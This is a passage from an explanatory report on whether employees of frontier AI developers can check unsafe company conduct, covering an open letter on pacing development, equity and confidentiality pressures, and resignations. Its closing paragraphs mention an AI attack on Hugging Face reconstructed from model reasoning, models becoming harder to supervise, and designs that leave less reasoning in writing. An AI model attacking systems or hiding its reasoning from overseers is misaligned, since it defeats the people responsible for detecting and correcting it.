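Wang had also helped to popularise "pacing", the idea of slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build tools to slow development if that became necessary.

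Wang later counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading developers. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry hold a norm of caution and are willing to say so under their own names. It is weaker evidence of how much they would give up for that norm. OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim, so its staff could sign without defying their employer, and nobody had to delay a model.

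A shared norm also doesn't determine what a company will do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers as being in a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the earlier testing example. Five months after his company dropped its promise to pause on its own, Amodei could sign the letter without contradicting himself because it asked for a common mechanism. Most signatories also have no say over when their company trains or releases a model.

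Staff and management can differ widely. In an earlier letter, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time for the arrangement that Anthropic had refused (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

### Why staff may become a weaker check

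Employees who own shares in their company lose money when it delays a profitable model. Shared rewards seemed to weaken promises in the die-roll studies, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that a rise in a company's market value could act as such a reward. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, which would make employees' shares easier to sell. Owning shares can also discourage people from speaking out after they leave. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, he risked about $2 million in shares, or 85% of his family's wealth.

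Confidentiality agreements have a similar effect. In a 2024 letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). OpenAI now says its confidentiality clauses may limit some public disclosures but not reports to regulators. Anonymity is a poor substitute because a company may be able to identify who spoke. AIWI describes a case in which OpenAI's security team used a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and email to work out who could have leaked information.

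The employees most likely to object are also among the most likely to leave. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. If worried employees keep leaving and the company replaces them with people comfortable with its record, objections will become rarer even though nobody has changed their mind. Coxon can no longer stop a test at Anthropic, though departures do make later exposure more likely because former staff can speak more freely. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

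AI agents could reduce the number of witnesses even if nobody resigned. If agents took over most of the work in the earlier example and left only three employees able to see a breach, the chance of a report would fall from 92% to 32%, and the company would correct 16% of breaches instead of 46%. Those three would also have a harder job. According to California's complaint, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI published research in autumn 2026 finding that models get harder to supervise as they get more capable.

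Agents leave detailed records, and OpenAI's researchers used the models' written reasoning to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. The three researchers OpenAI later fired had warned colleagues about new model designs that would leave less of that reasoning in writing. An employee with full access to such a model's logs could still be unable to tell whether anything had gone wrong.
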